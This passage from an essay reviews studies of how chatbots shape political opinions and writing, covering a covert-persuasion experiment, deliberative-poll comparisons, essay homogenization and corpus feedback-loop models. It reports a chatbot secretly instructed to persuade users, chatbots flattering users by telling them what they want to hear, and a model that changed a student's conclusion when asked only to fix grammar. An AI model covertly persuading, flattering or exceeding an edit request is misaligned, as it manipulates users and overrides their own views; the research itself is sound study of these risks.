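| On a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the payment | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. This explains only part of why it had a smaller effect than the open conversation. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If it influenced people only through those conversations, its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations implies an effect of about 0.07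 (0.034 / 0.51) on the people it reached. That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Some users noticed. They rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the normal chatbot rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it.

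Persuasion worked better when people discussed the topic. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues had paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. A version instructed to be favourable moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that models can be more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. It therefore matters how often people talk to chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

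These results make it hard to believe Barnes's claim that every output reinforces some narratives, at least if "reinforces" means a noticeable effect on readers. They are less informative about a general slant. The experiment covered a single policy that few Americans think about much, and the chatbot argued against what each user already believed. A chatbot's usual slant affects many subjects at once, and the chatbot often agrees with the user. An experiment that measures whether people change their minds could easily miss an effect that keeps them from doing so.

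### Judging the influence

A chatbot may change someone's mind harmlessly, by telling them something they didn't know. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging chatbots against deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change minds.

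The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots, which were not told to persuade anyone. Most participants discussed policies from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group discussed travel. The study covered 65 proposals, about half of them on how chatbots should behave. Around 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern.

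However, talking to the chatbots barely changed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots tell users what they want to hear, which a room full of people with other opinions is less likely to do. They didn't test this explanation.

The resemblance to deliberation is some evidence against crude manipulation, but it doesn't rule out a slant, because a correlation can't show whether the chatbots moved people further than the polls did. It is also weak evidence about hegemony in Gramsci's sense. Experts choose the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and the comparison won't reveal an assumption that appears in both those materials and the chatbots' answers.

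The six chatbots had similar effects, with no significant difference overall. This is surprising, given how much companies' models differ when researchers measure their slant directly. One possible reason is that participants steered the conversations, so each chatbot's default position mattered less.

### Better stories, less variety

The evidence on writing is stronger than the evidence on opinions. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers plot ideas from a language model. According to *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), the ideas made individual stories more creative but also made different writers' stories more alike. The stories varied less because the model's suggestions were similar.

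*Diverse AI Personas* then extended the experiment by using ten personas to generate 300 plots. Stories based on these plots were about as diverse as stories by people working alone. The loss of variety may therefore depend on giving everyone the same assistant, which a company could change.

Padmakumar and He found a similar loss in argumentative essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that people who wrote with a feedback-tuned model produced essays that were more alike in vocabulary and content. It also points out that most earlier studies compared text written entirely by models with text written entirely by people. For example, *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a finding that human essays add two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays do. That comparison shows what would happen if models replaced human writers, but it doesn't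 measure the effect of people writing with a model's help.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini and let them choose how much to use it. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The others had it write much of the text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

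The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but not how heavily people used it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, which would also produce more neutral essays. The essays don't show whether anyone's opinion changed. Still, if people with firm opinions publish neutral text, their readers will see less disagreement than exists.

In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. When the students revised their own essays, they made small changes in different directions. The models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, often towards a more favourable view of the cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for them, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar,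 changed this to say that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The students could not reject such edits in this test, though a careful user might.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found signs of this influence inside an institution. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, each of which had one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to a model gave scores about one point higher on average. They also put less weight on clarity and significance, and more on whether other researchers could reproduce the work. Reviewers who submit such text may be changing what counts as good research without deciding to. Althusser looked for ideology in institutional routines, so this evidence is closer to his idea of it than any survey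 of opinions is.

### What the review measures and what it predicts

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), which appeared in a journal in March 2026, makes the broadest claims about lost variety. It cites studies that found declining variety of style on Reddit and in scientific writing. It also cites research in which college application essays written by models disproportionately resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within groups. These findings are measurements, but a decline on a website can have other causes, such as a change in who posts there.

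Their warnings about thought are forecasts. They write that models "risk standardizing language and reasoning", and that this could weaken societies' ability to solve problems. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, their university's account of the paper, Grimmett leaves out the word "risk" and says that chatbots are already standardising how people think. Grimmett also quotes Sourati's prediction that people who never use a chatbot will feel pressure to write like those who do. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

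Sharpening and post-training are more likely causes of sameness than next-token prediction, which Sourati and colleagues partly blame because they say it smooths over outliers. Next-token prediction is trained with cross-entropy, which rewards a model for matching the frequency of rare continuations too.

### When model text returns to the corpus

Sourati and colleagues share Zuckerman's fear of a feedback loop, in which developers train new models on text that earlier models helped to write.

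Suppose 64% of human writing on rent control supports it, and a chatbot running at a temperature of 0.5 supports it 76% of the time. If a quarter of the next corpus comes from this chatbot, support in the corpus rises to 67%. A new chatbot trained on that corpus, at the same temperature, supports rent control about 80% of the time, which raises support in the following corpus to 68%. After many rounds, support settles at about 69%, because three quarters of each corpus still comes from people who write as they always did. If half of every corpus came from chatbots, support would settle at about 79%, so in this example the loop exaggerates the majority view without eliminating the minority view.

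The result depends on people continuing to write independently. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people often deferred to a biased AI. They judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from writing about politics, but if writers defer in the same way, the human part of the corpus will shift too.

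### When do writers converge?

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model what happens when writers adapt to a chatbot. They represent a style as a set of probabilities, such as how often a writer uses "but" instead of "however". Each time a writer uses the model, their style changes as follows:

new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style]

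Here α (alpha) is how quickly the writer adapts, and λ (lambda) is how strongly they conform to the model. Both are between 0 and 1. As long as α is above zero, the writer always ends up at the mixture in square brackets, and α affects only how quickly they get there.

Suppose that Ana prefers "but" 90% of the time, Ben prefers it 50% of the time, and the model uses it 20% of the time. The rule gives these long-run results:

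| Situation | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conformity (λ = 0) | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Half conformity (λ = 0.5) | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Full conformity (λ = 1) | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Half conformity, with the model retrained on both writers | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Half conformity, with a personal model for each writer | 83% | 57% | 27 points |

The writers become identical only if they conform completely. If both conform partly and to the same degree, they keep a fixed share of their original difference, however long they use the model. Retraining the model on their writing changes the style they move towards but not the gap between them. The last row assumes that half of each personal model's new text comes from its own user and the other half comes equally from both writers, which preserves more of the difference.

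The retraining result also complicates Zuckerman's fear that the loop will entrench the outlook of the original writers. In the fourth row, the model ends up using "but" 70% of the time, the average of Ana's and Ben's preferences, regardless of its starting figure of 20%. The people who publish the most new text determine where the model ends up. But the rule leaves out sharpening, and real developers keep old text in their corpora, so the original writers would probably retain more influence than they do in this example.

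Thejaswi and colleagues also examine why people might conform too much. Writing like the model can make a text easier to read, which benefits the writer. But part of the loss falls on other people, whose writing stands out less when there is less variety around it. Under the paper's assumptions, anyone who conforms at all therefore conforms more than is best for the group, if the others value distinctiveness. If nobody values it, convergence does no harm.

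The researchers haven't fitted the model to data, so nobody knows what λ is for real writers. It also covers only style, not opinions, and assumes that people's preferences never change. Sourati argues that chatbots redefine "what counts as credible speech", which would change those preferences. If Ana came to prefer the language model's style, she would move closer to it even with a low λ, and her preference would no longer keep her writing different from Ben's.
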